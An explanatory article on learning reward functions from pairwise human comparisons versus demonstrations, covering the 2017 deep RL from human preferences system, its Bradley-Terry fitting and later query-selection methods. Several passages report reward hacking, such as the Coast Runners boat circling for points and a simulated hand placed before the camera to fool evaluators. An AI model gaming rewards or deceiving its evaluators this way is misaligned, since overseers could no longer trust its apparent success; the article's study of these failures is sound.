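# Learning reward functions from pairwise human comparisons when no demonstrations are available

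## Two ways to infer what a machine should aim for

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers the goal of a task from people instead of being given a rule written by a programmer. It has two main forms. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations, recordings of an expert performing the task. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons, in which a person watches two short clips of the machine's own attempts and picks the better one. Comparisons matter most when nobody can supply a demonstration, because the machine must then infer the whole goal from them. It is hard to say how far to trust a goal inferred this way, partly because "trust" can mean several things.

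Both forms grew out of reinforcement learning, the training of machines by trial and error. Take Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use as a test body, and suppose that it should learn to do a backflip. At each moment the simulator supplies a state s: the height and tilt of the torso, the speed of the joints and so on. The learner responds with an action a, here a set of forces at the joints, and the simulated physics produce the next state. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. A reward function r gives a number to every step, and the learner keeps adjusting its policy to make the expected value of this total as large as it can:

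r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count more than late ones. In this set-up, only the reward function distinguishes a backflip from a fall.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Some tasks have a built-in reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A backflip has no built-in score. A reward of 1 for a finished backflip and 0 for everything else would be accurate, but an untrained agent that only flails would never receive the 1 and so would have nothing to learn from. Engineers usually replace such all-or-nothing rewards with denser ones that also reward steps along the way, which they find by ad hoc trial and error, according to Booth, Knox and colleagues.

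For Hopper, that process took two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the backflip reward that the company's researchers ended up with:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot flipped, but the researchers found the result much less elegant than a flip learned from human comparisons. The formula has no term for landing, and its weights of 0.3 for height and 0.05 for backward speed do not follow from anything about backflips.

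Arbitrary weights are a bigger worry where more is at stake. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) describes a medical study whose reward function assigned −60 to the death of a patient. The number is arbitrary, and a different one could lead to a different treatment policy, but the only way to find out is to try it. Driving has a milder form of the same problem, since drivers constantly trade speed against comfort and distance to other cars but can't say how much weight they give each. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives this difficulty as the reason for learning the trade-off from an expert.

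A learner can also collect a badly chosen reward without doing the task. The standard example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made well known. According to DeepMind (2020), the learner received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which was meant to help it reach the finish, but it went in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Badly chosen rewards also occur outside games. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from published driving research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

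### Showing the task, or judging attempts at it

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's recorded states and actions to infer a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses this function to train a policy by trial and error. Most versions repeat the process several times, comparing the policy's behaviour with the expert's and revising the reward function each time.

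In preference-based learning, the learner makes the attempts instead of the person. The attempts are bad at first, and the person says which of two is closer to a backflip. A program then finds the reward function that best fits the choices so far, using a formula that converts rewards into probabilities of choice. The learner trains on that estimate and produces new attempts for the person to compare.

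Both methods produce a learned reward, which is an estimate of the true reward, the reward function that would express what people actually want. One could instead train a machine to copy the expert's actions. The usual problem with copying is that small errors carry the machine into situations the expert never met, where it has no example to follow, and the errors compound (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). A machine with a reward function can practise in those situations and learn what to do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). This is a strong argument for learning rewards, provided that the learned reward is close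 to the true one.

### When nobody can demonstrate

One obstacle to demonstrating a backflip is Hopper's body, which has a single leg and no arms. No person can perform a backflip with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives this as a main reason for using comparisons, since people struggle to control a robot that has many joints and a very non-human shape. Filming a gymnast doesn't solve this, because inverse reinforcement learning usually needs the expert's actions as well as the states, and the film contains no forces for Hopper's joints. Some methods learn from sequences of states alone, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but someone still has to produce a suitable sequence.

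In other cases, people can't demonstrate the task because they lack the skill. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback. A learner that follows the trainer's judgement may end up performing better than the trainer could have demonstrated.

Sometimes no expert exists because nobody knows what the right behaviour looks like. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes this problem in swarm robotics, in which many small, unreliable robots work together. The goal is set for the whole swarm, but the program runs on each robot, so the designer must work out what each robot should do from a description of what the swarm should achieve. A person can't take the place of one of the robots to demonstrate the behaviour, but she can watch two attempts and say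 which went better.

Even when demonstrations exist, they may be poor. Akrour and colleagues saw this as the main weakness of learning from demonstrations, which treats the expert's behaviour as optimal when it generally isn't, especially if the expert and robot have different senses and limbs. The learner's own attempts are at least always within the robot's abilities.

Learning from comparisons depends on people being able to recognise good behaviour that they cannot produce. Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, for example, though few could demonstrate one. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) ranks what a person might be asked to do by the expertise required, from most to least: rewarding every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the machine's attempt, and comparing two attempts.

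Comparisons give the learner less information than demonstrations, though. A good demonstration shows the learner behaviour that is better than everything it has tried so far, while a comparison shows only which of two attempts a person prefers, and both may be terrible. People also judge worst at the start and end of training. Akrour and colleagues observed that errors are likely at both stages, because early attempts can all look equally hopeless and late ones nearly equally good.

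### From small problems to deep networks

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour and identified its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. As a rule of thumb, they proposed choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Inverse reinforcement learning has since produced helicopter aerobatics, and Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application, a model of route choice with 360 million parameters that Google fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps.

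Learning from comparisons began about a decade later, on much smaller problems. In Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method, the robot demonstrated a policy and the expert ranked it against earlier ones. The program described each attempt by the share of time the robot spent in each of its sensor-and-motor states, and learned a weight for each share. The researchers tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their behaviour. The expert's patience was the limiting factor, and they estimated that the method had to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) presented their next method, which chose more carefully which attempt to show next. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and managing a course of cancer treatment.

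Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole attempts with short clips that began from the same state, reasoning that people find these easier to assess. The clips lasted ten time steps for most tasks. Their program inferred the expert's intended policy directly, without first learning a reward function. The expert in their experiments was a program that knew the target policy and answered with some random error.

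Fürnkranz and colleagues took a more formal approach that let a person call two courses of behaviour incomparable, whereas numerical rewards put all courses in a single order from worst to best. For example, a treatment that shrinks a tumour but poisons the patient need not rank above or below a gentler one that works less well. They also noticed that annotated chess games already contain many human judgements, since commentators mark moves as blunders or as excellent without giving them a number.

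By 2014 the number of answers needed had become very low. Akrour and colleagues needed about 30 for a grid of 25 squares, 15 for balancing a simulated bicycle and only two for balancing a pole on a cart. Nao, a real humanoid robot, learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand after 10 answers in a version with 13 states, and after 24 in a version with 20. The counts were low largely because the problems were small and the scores were simple weighted sums. In the grid and pole tests, a program played the user. When the learner in the grid test underestimated its user's competence, it chose less informative attempts to show, and the simulated user then made more mistakes.

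Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning in 2017, using neural networks for both the policy and the learned reward. They applied it to Atari games and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, where no one had picked out the relevant quantities in advance. People compared clips of one or two seconds. This took about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's methods but less than ten times as much human time, and the simulated robot Hopper learned to do a backflip. Current work on robot arms, such as *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), still builds on this scheme. Human answers remain slow and expensive, however. *SPEAR* (2026) notes that many systems rely on a scripted judge with access to the true reward, which it calls unrealistic, and that researchers are now trying vision-language models as judges.

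### Four tests of trust

A researcher who reports that a learned reward "works" may mean any of four things:

- Prediction: the learned reward predicts people's choices between clips that played no part in the fitting.
- Performance: a policy trained on the learned reward scores well on the true reward.
- Acceptance: people who watch the resulting behaviour agree that it is what they wanted.
- Robustness: the result holds when conditions change, for instance with new surroundings or a different person giving the answers.

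Prediction is the easiest to check, since it only requires some comparisons that were not used for training. Checking performance requires knowing the true reward, which in practice limits it to simulators and games. Tasks such as the backflip have no agreed score, so Christiano and colleagues relied on acceptance instead. They stated the goal in words and published videos of the result.

Good prediction does not guarantee any of the other three. The comparisons held back for testing usually come from the same pool of clips as the rest, while training pushes the policy towards whatever the learned reward scores highest, including behaviour that appears in no clip. Suppose all the early clips of Hopper show it toppling over, and people prefer the ones in which it topples backwards. A learned reward that favours backward rotation could predict all of those choices, but a policy trained on it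 might roll along the floor indefinitely.

Something similar happened in the video game Pong when Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their system only on comparisons from the beginning of training. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers. The learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and some policies avoided losing points without trying to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The experiment measured how the policies played, not how well the learned reward predicted unseen choices, so it is only indirect evidence about those predictions. It does show that flawless answers aren't enough if they concern the wrong clips. The researchers concluded that people should keep comparing clips while the policy trains.

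Evaluators can also accept behavior that fails at the task. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help them judge depth. Better pictures solved this case because the problem was what people could see. They wouldn't have helped with the driving game Enduro, where Christiano and colleagues trained a car to keep level with the traffic. The car did so almost exactly for much of the game, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

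## How a reward function is fitted to comparisons

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 trains its policy together with a reward network, which takes a state and an action and returns r̂(s, a), the current estimate of the reward for that step. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total of r̂.
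2. A program cuts short clips out of the recorded attempts and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The person answers "left", "right", "equal" or "cannot tell".
4. The program refits the reward network to the answers so far.

These steps all run at the same time. New attempts keep arriving while the person is still answering, and the policy trains on the newest version of the reward network. Because the reward keeps changing, the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with such changes. They also added a small bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring.

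With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, which lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 time steps) and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games (25 steps). People typically took three to five seconds to answer at these lengths.

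Most of the people comparing clips were contractors, who worked from goals that the researchers had already put into words. For Hopper's ordinary task, they were instructed to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. In both cases they had to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the machine had reached that situation. For the backflip, the researchers compared the clips themselves.

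Early answers matter most, because the policy has no other information about the task. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons were between clips of an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of comparisons then fell steadily, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. In the Atari games, the reward network trained on 500 such early comparisons before the policy began to learn, because a policy first trained on a meaningless reward may never recover.

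### From choices to numbers

A person's answer contains no numbers, so the program needs a choice model to connect it to the rewards. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R₁ be the sum of r̂ over all steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same for clip 2. These sums are the clips' partial returns. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

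P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The difference between two clips' summed rewards gives the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The sums have no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in the clip something happens.

Suppose that the reward network gives two clips of Hopper totals of 3.0 and 2.0. The formula gives

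P = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731

so the person should pick the first clip about 73 times in 100. The researchers then allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which brings the figure to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

To fit the network, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities matches what happened:

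loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person picked clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. If the person answered "equal", both are 0.5. The program leaves out pairs the person marked "cannot tell". In the example, the loss is −ln 0.708, or about 0.35, if the person picks clip 1, which the network rated more likely to be chosen. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.292, or about 1.23. The program then changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.

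In this model, the program infers how much better one clip is solely from how consistently people choose it. If people shown similar pairs pick the first clip 73 per cent of the time, the best fit is a gap of 1.0 between the totals (leaving the random-answer allowance aside). If they always pick the first clip, no finite gap is the best fit, because a wider one always lowers the loss a little more. The gap then stops growing because the researchers place limits on the network and because the same network must also account for all the other comparisons.

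Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose that both clips last 25 steps and that the network adds 2 to the reward of every step. The totals become 53.0 and 52.0, but the gap is still 1.0 and the probability is still 0.731. The added constant is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total. But if an attempt can end early, a bonus of 2 per step makes it worthwhile to prolong the attempt, and a penalty of 2 per step makes it worthwhile to finish quickly, perhaps by falling over.

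### Safeguards

A large network can fit a few hundred comparisons in many ways, most of them useless. The 2017 system therefore trains an ensemble of reward networks, usually three. Each network trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The program averages their outputs, so a mistake made by only one network has less effect.

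For each network, the program also holds out about 37 per cent (1/e) of the data and checks the loss on these unseen comparisons. If the network does much worse on them than on its training data, it has memorised answers instead of finding a pattern. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights inside the network, counters this. The program adjusts the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which guards only against failures of prediction.

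Normalisation sets the missing zero point by shifting the rewards to an average of zero. It also rescales them to a fixed spread, because reinforcement learning algorithms have settings that work only for rewards of a certain size. Rescaling doesn't change which policy is best, since doubling every reward, for example, doubles every policy's total.

The allowance for random answers limits how much a mistaken answer can affect the fit. Without it, the formula gives a mistake about two very different clips almost no probability. If the totals differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key, the loss is about 10, and training may distort the network badly to fit that one answer. With the allowance, the loss can't exceed about 3. The researchers reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is.

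As another safeguard, the program chooses which pairs to ask about. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network in the ensemble predict the answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5 each for another. The average is 0.5 both times, but only an answer about the first pair would show that one of the networks is wrong. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer is expected to improve the policy most, but that takes far more computation.

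The last safeguard concerns the experiment more than the fit. In the standard version of Hopper, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, and a learner could work out from this alone that falling is bad. The researchers therefore removed such endings and put a penalty in the hidden true reward instead, which the learner had to discover through comparisons. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens. And they dropped a term from the robots' true reward that punished large forces at the joints, because people can't see forces in a video. That last change was fair for a test, but comparing clips can't teach a robot to protect an overheating motor if the clips don't show the overheating.

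### Getting more out of each answer

The system needed 900 answers to learn the backflip. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a backflip with 50 answers. The researchers acted as judges in both cases. Much of the difference came from what each system did between questions.

The 2017 algorithms learn from each attempt once and then discard it, partly because its rewards go out of date when the reward network changes. Lee and colleagues kept every attempt in memory and recalculated all the rewards after each update to the reward network, so the policy could still learn from early attempts much later in training.

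They also postponed the first question because clips of an untrained policy are hard to judge. The robot first explores with no goal except novelty. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states in its memory, which pushes it towards states unlike those it has visited. By the time the person judges the clips, they show a range of distinct movements.

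*PEBBLE* added another rule for choosing questions, which selects the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On a four-legged walking task, both this rule and ensemble disagreement worked better than random choice, but neither helped on simpler tasks. The two rules differ on a pair like the second one above, where all three networks give 0.5. Ensemble disagreement skips such a pair, while the newer rule ranks it at the top, even if the clips really are equally good.

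### Questions that people can answer

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 starts from the problem that a question can be informative in theory but impossible for a person to answer. *PEBBLE*'s rule is especially prone to this, because when the network predicts a probability of 0.5 for a pair, a person often couldn't choose between the clips either. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the example of a clip in which the robot hardly moves. The program may select it because the networks' predictions are uncertain, but the answer provides little information about the task and may well be wrong. *SENIOR* therefore selects clips with plenty of movement and pairs those in which the robot moves in clearly different directions.

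*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses past answers to learn which pairs are clear. A network places every clip as a point in an abstract space. Training moves two points apart if people could tell the clips apart, and together if they couldn't. A second training term gathers the preferred clips on one side and the rejected ones on the other. The program then favours pairs separated by distances at which clear answers have been common, and picks among them by ensemble disagreement. In an experiment, human judges found the pairs chosen this way easier to tell apart.

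Clips can also look alike because they all come from one policy that changes only gradually. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) worked with four-legged robots and trained a new policy from scratch after every reward update, so people compared clips from policies with no shared history. Another network estimated whether a person could tell two policies apart, and each new policy was rewarded for being distinguishable (weight 0.6) and for performing well (weight 0.4). This makes the comparisons easier, but it trains the policies partly to look different, which isn't part of the task.

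When a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) answers in place of a person, each question takes computing time and the model often doesn't choose either clip. *SPEAR* multiplies the expected information from a pair by the estimated chance of getting an answer. A pair with information 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of an answer scores 0.09, which is below the 0.32 for a pair with information 0.4 and an 80 per cent chance. *SPEAR* also found that the model was biased towards whichever clip came later and mixed up details between the two. Having the model analyse each clip separately before comparing them reduced both problems.

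Choosing good questions one at a time is slow, because the program has to refit the reward after each answer while the person waits. Asking ten at once avoids these waits, but the ten most informative pairs are often near copies of each other. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses a mathematical tool that favours sets of pairs which are both informative and unlike each other. Several people can then answer in parallel. However, the program chooses the tenth question without knowing the first nine answers, so the method needs more questions overall.

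A comparison can also cover more than two clips, and a ranking of three clips gives the order of all three pairs. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model ranks a group of clips, and the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, converts the ranking into rewards. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best clip in the group, then of the best of those left. If three clips have totals of 3, 2 and 1, the first has a 0.665 probability of being ranked best, and the second then has a 0.731 probability of beating the third, so the probability of ranking the clips in that order is 0.486.

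Selecting for clarity may have a drawback that these methods don't remove. A reward network trained mostly on easy pairs gets little information about the fine distinctions that matter late in training, when all the attempts are fairly good.

### Which moment earned the preference

Even a clear answer applies to a whole clip, while the policy needs a reward for every step. If a five-step clip has a total reward of 3.0, each step could be worth 0.6, or the last step could be worth 3.0 and the others nothing. A single comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities, but they would train the policy differently. The program can narrow down the reward for each step if it has answers about enough overlapping clips, but a few hundred answers are often too few.

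Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, objected to two assumptions in the standard formula. It counts every moment in a clip equally, although people are swayed by remarkable ones such as a fall. And it scores each step without regard to what came before, although the person watched the clip in order. They replaced the plain sum by a weighted one:

R = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

Here r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ can depend on the whole clip. If all the weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this reduces to the standard formula. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns both quantities from the human comparisons. The weights help to explain the human judgements, but the policy is trained on r̂ₜ without them.

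*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) trains its reward-like score for actions on whole clips, so it uses the score only on whole clips. The policy learns to imitate recorded clips, each weighted by exp(A/λ), where A is the clip's score and λ sets how strongly the weighting favors high-scoring clips. With λ at 1, a clip that scores 3.0 counts 2.7 times as much as one that scores 2.0. This removes the unreliable step-by-step estimates, but every action in a good clip gets the same credit, including a stumble in the middle.

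A comparison alone doesn't show why the person preferred a clip. If Hopper spins backwards and jumps higher in the same clip, the person may have preferred it for the spin or the jump. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people add a reason to each choice, and the program infers the reward from both. This seems a natural way to keep the learned reward from favouring something that merely accompanied the good behaviour, though it gives up some of the simplicity that made comparisons attractive.

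### Wrong answers, and doing without a reward network

People also make plain mistakes. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite estimates that between 5 and 38 per cent of answers are wrong in realistic conditions, a high rate for a method that treats every answer as correct. They split up the pairs, putting all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another. They then train a network to summarise each set as a list of numbers, so that random halves of the same set get similar summaries and the two sets get different ones. The reward at each step is the similarity between the attempt so far and the summary of the preferred set.

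A few mislabelled clips hardly change such a summary. Policies trained this way did about equally well when 0 to 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, though at 40 per cent this method and all the others tested did worse. The summary doesn't record which clip beat which, so a clumsy attempt that beat a terrible one goes into the preferred set beside the best attempts. That may matter little for a fixed collection of recordings with plenty of good behaviour, but it looks risky early in training, when all the winning attempts are clumsy.

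In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) do without a reward network. They object that it takes extra memory and computation, can overfit, meets clips unlike those it trained on, and usually has no true reward to be checked against. Their program collects several judgements on the same pair of clips and inverts the choice formula to estimate the difference in return. If 73.1 per cent of the judgements favour the first clip, its estimated return is 1.0 higher. The policy then shifts towards the actions in the better clip, and shifts further when the difference is larger.

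This approach still relies on the assumptions behind the choice model. Assmus and colleagues suppose that a hidden reward function produces the answers, through a similar formula that also counts how promising the end of the clip looks, but they never estimate that function. Asking for several judgements per pair is expensive when the judges are people, and if they all agree, inverting the formula gives an infinite gap between the two clips, which the program has to cap. Clip length also matters more than before, and both their analysis and a small experiment favour an intermediate length. Because the approach produces no explicit reward function, the learned goal can't be inspected or reused on another machine.

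### What a comparison does not supply

All of these methods improve what the program can learn about the goal. The program also has to learn how to reach that goal, and human comparisons help very little with this.

A comparison contains no model of the robot's physics. For example, a person's preference for one clip of Hopper over another does not show what would happen if the robot pushed harder with its knee. In the 2017 experiments, the learner found out by trying. This was easy because a simulator can run for millions of steps while a person answers a few hundred questions. On real hardware, every step takes time and causes wear. Biyik and colleagues assume that the physics are known, so their program can compute in advance what each clip would look like.

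In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have the robot learn the physics as it acts. They train one ensemble of networks to predict reward, another to predict the next state from the current state and action, and a third to estimate the reward beyond the planning horizon. The robot simulates many action sequences and takes the first step of the one with the highest score. The score is the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty in each of the three ensembles, so the robot seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. The program asks for comparisons between clips that have high predicted reward and for which the reward ensemble's predictions are uncertain. On difficult simulated robot-arm tasks, where a program that knew the true reward answered the questions, this method did better than either ensemble disagreement or *PEBBLE*'s rule.

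Comparisons also don't supply a safe policy to start from. Training begins with random movements, and the person can mark a crash as bad only after watching it. Some of the improvements make this problem worse. *PEBBLE*'s opening phase drives the robot towards unfamiliar states, and *UBP2* rewards uncertainty, although Nabail and colleagues mention that other researchers use the same kind of uncertainty to keep a robot away from unfamiliar situations. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but a real machine that can break itself or hurt someone needs a tolerable policy from another source before the person is asked for the first comparison.

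A machine can avoid taking risks while it learns by using a fixed set of recordings, as in *CLARIFY*, *PAWS* and *Similarity as Reward Alignment*. But someone has to make the recordings first, and they need to include good behaviour. Some of those that Kim and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks came from people steering the arm by remote control. In such a test, the reward function comes from comparisons alone, but the policy also learns from something very close to demonstrations.

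Finally, a comparison doesn't include an example of success. *SPEAR* calls the resulting problem a "bootstrapping paradox", because the robot needs a reward to produce behaviour worth comparing but has to learn that reward from comparisons. Hopper can learn gradually because half a rotation is visibly better than none. But a robot arm that has to open a drawer may move for hours without touching the handle, which gives people no reason to prefer one attempt over another. In *SPEAR*, the vision-language model therefore writes a rough reward function in code, using only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. The robot trains on this until it stops improving, then switches to the reward learned from comparisons. The researchers used this method to teach a real two-armed robot, Mobile ALOHA, three tasks without demonstrations. By the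 time the comparisons took over, though, the robot had already reached the right part of the task using the kind of hand-written reward that comparisons were meant to replace.

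## What demonstrations achieved in helicopter flight and driving

Unlike a comparison, a demonstration provides an example of success. Skilled drivers and model-helicopter pilots can record one in minutes, and researchers have used such recordings to infer reward functions since 2004. Methods that learn from comparisons are usually judged against the results. But much of what the experts contributed in these projects was something other than a reward function.

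### Matching an expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, measured quantities that the designer lists in advance:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

In driving, φ₁ might be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ might be 1 if the car is in the right lane. The designer supplies the features, and the learner must work without knowing their weights.

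With a reward of this form, a policy's expected total reward depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates. Abbeel and Ng call these discounted totals the policy's feature expectations, μ:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

expected total reward = w · μ(π)

Two policies with the same μ earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's μ therefore does as well as the expert on the true reward, even if it never learns the true weights. If the two μ are instead at most ε apart, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the total rewards differ by at most ε.

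The algorithm looks for such a match in a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and estimate its μ.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is no larger than ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, estimate its μ and go back to step 2.

Suppose there are only two features, the share of time in collision and the share of time in the right lane. The expert's values are (0, 0.6) and the first policy's are (0.2, 0.2). The widest margin comes from weights that point from the policy towards the expert, about −0.45 for collisions and 0.89 for the right lane. Suppose the policy trained on these weights never collides but spends 90 per cent of its time in the right lane. The next weights are then about −0.96 and −0.27. They penalise the right lane, even though the expert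 prefers it, because the latest policy spends more time there than the expert does.

The loop ends with a collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or the program can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average μ close to the expert's. While the gap is larger than ε, each round shrinks the distance between the expert and the best mixture by at least a fixed proportion, so the loop must stop. The number of rounds is at most of the order of

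k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1−γ)ε) )

Abbeel and Ng also proved how many recorded runs m are enough to come within ε of the expert with probability 1−δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Both formulas depend on the number of features but not on the size of the state space. The second is very cautious. It gives about 19,000 runs for 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total, and 95 per cent confidence. But in a test on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, a few runs brought the learner close to the expert, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions needed.

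The guarantee covers only behaviour, and the algorithm may never recover the reward function. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified remains, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". Matching also reproduces an imperfect expert's mistakes, so a policy that matches the features of a driver who sometimes crashes will sometimes crash too.

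### Five ways to drive on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng's driving test used a simulated car that travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. The policy could steer it into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features recorded the car's position and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For instance, the "nice" style put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" style involved hitting as many cars as possible. The researchers ran the loop for 30 rounds per style and picked a policy by inspection.

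All five policies recognisably reproduced the demonstrated driving styles. The nice driver and the matching policy both spent about 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. The nasty driver spent 12 per cent of the time in collision, and the matching policy 13 per cent. There was no true reward to score the policies on, so this is evidence only that the researchers found them acceptable, and the same researchers had chosen which policies to show.

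The learned weights mostly made sense, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will, and the fifth driving style shows why. This driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, neither seeking nor avoiding collisions. The learned reward still gives collisions a small bonus of 0.009, compared with 0.81 for the middle lane. The lane term far outweighs the bonus on this road, but it might not if someone reused the reward function on a road with no middle lane.

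Reward weights learned in one place can be useful in another. Ge's slides *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe later work in which researchers demonstrated driving in one car park, then used the learned weights to plan routes through another. The reward traded off smoothness, curvature and distance to obstacles, and the demonstrated driving styles included a sloppy one and one that allowed reversing.

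### A probability for every path

Feature matching leaves a choice open, since many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a rule from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to any particular path. If f(ζ) lists the feature totals along a path ζ, this distribution is

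P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is exact when every action has a certain outcome, as on a road map, and Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation elsewhere.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with more alternatives, and it is likewise fitted to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The model treats a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the driver could have taken, whereas a comparison is a choice between only two clips. One demonstration can therefore carry far more information than one comparison, provided that the driver was in fact choosing among all those paths.

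To fit the weights, the program repeatedly moves them in the direction

(expert's average features) − (average features that the current weights predict)

If taxi drivers make two left turns per trip and the model predicts three, the weight on left turns goes down. Once the model's predictions match the drivers' behavior on every feature, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here as well. An imperfect demonstration is also less of a problem than in methods that need the expert to be strictly better than every alternative, because the model gives it a lower probability.

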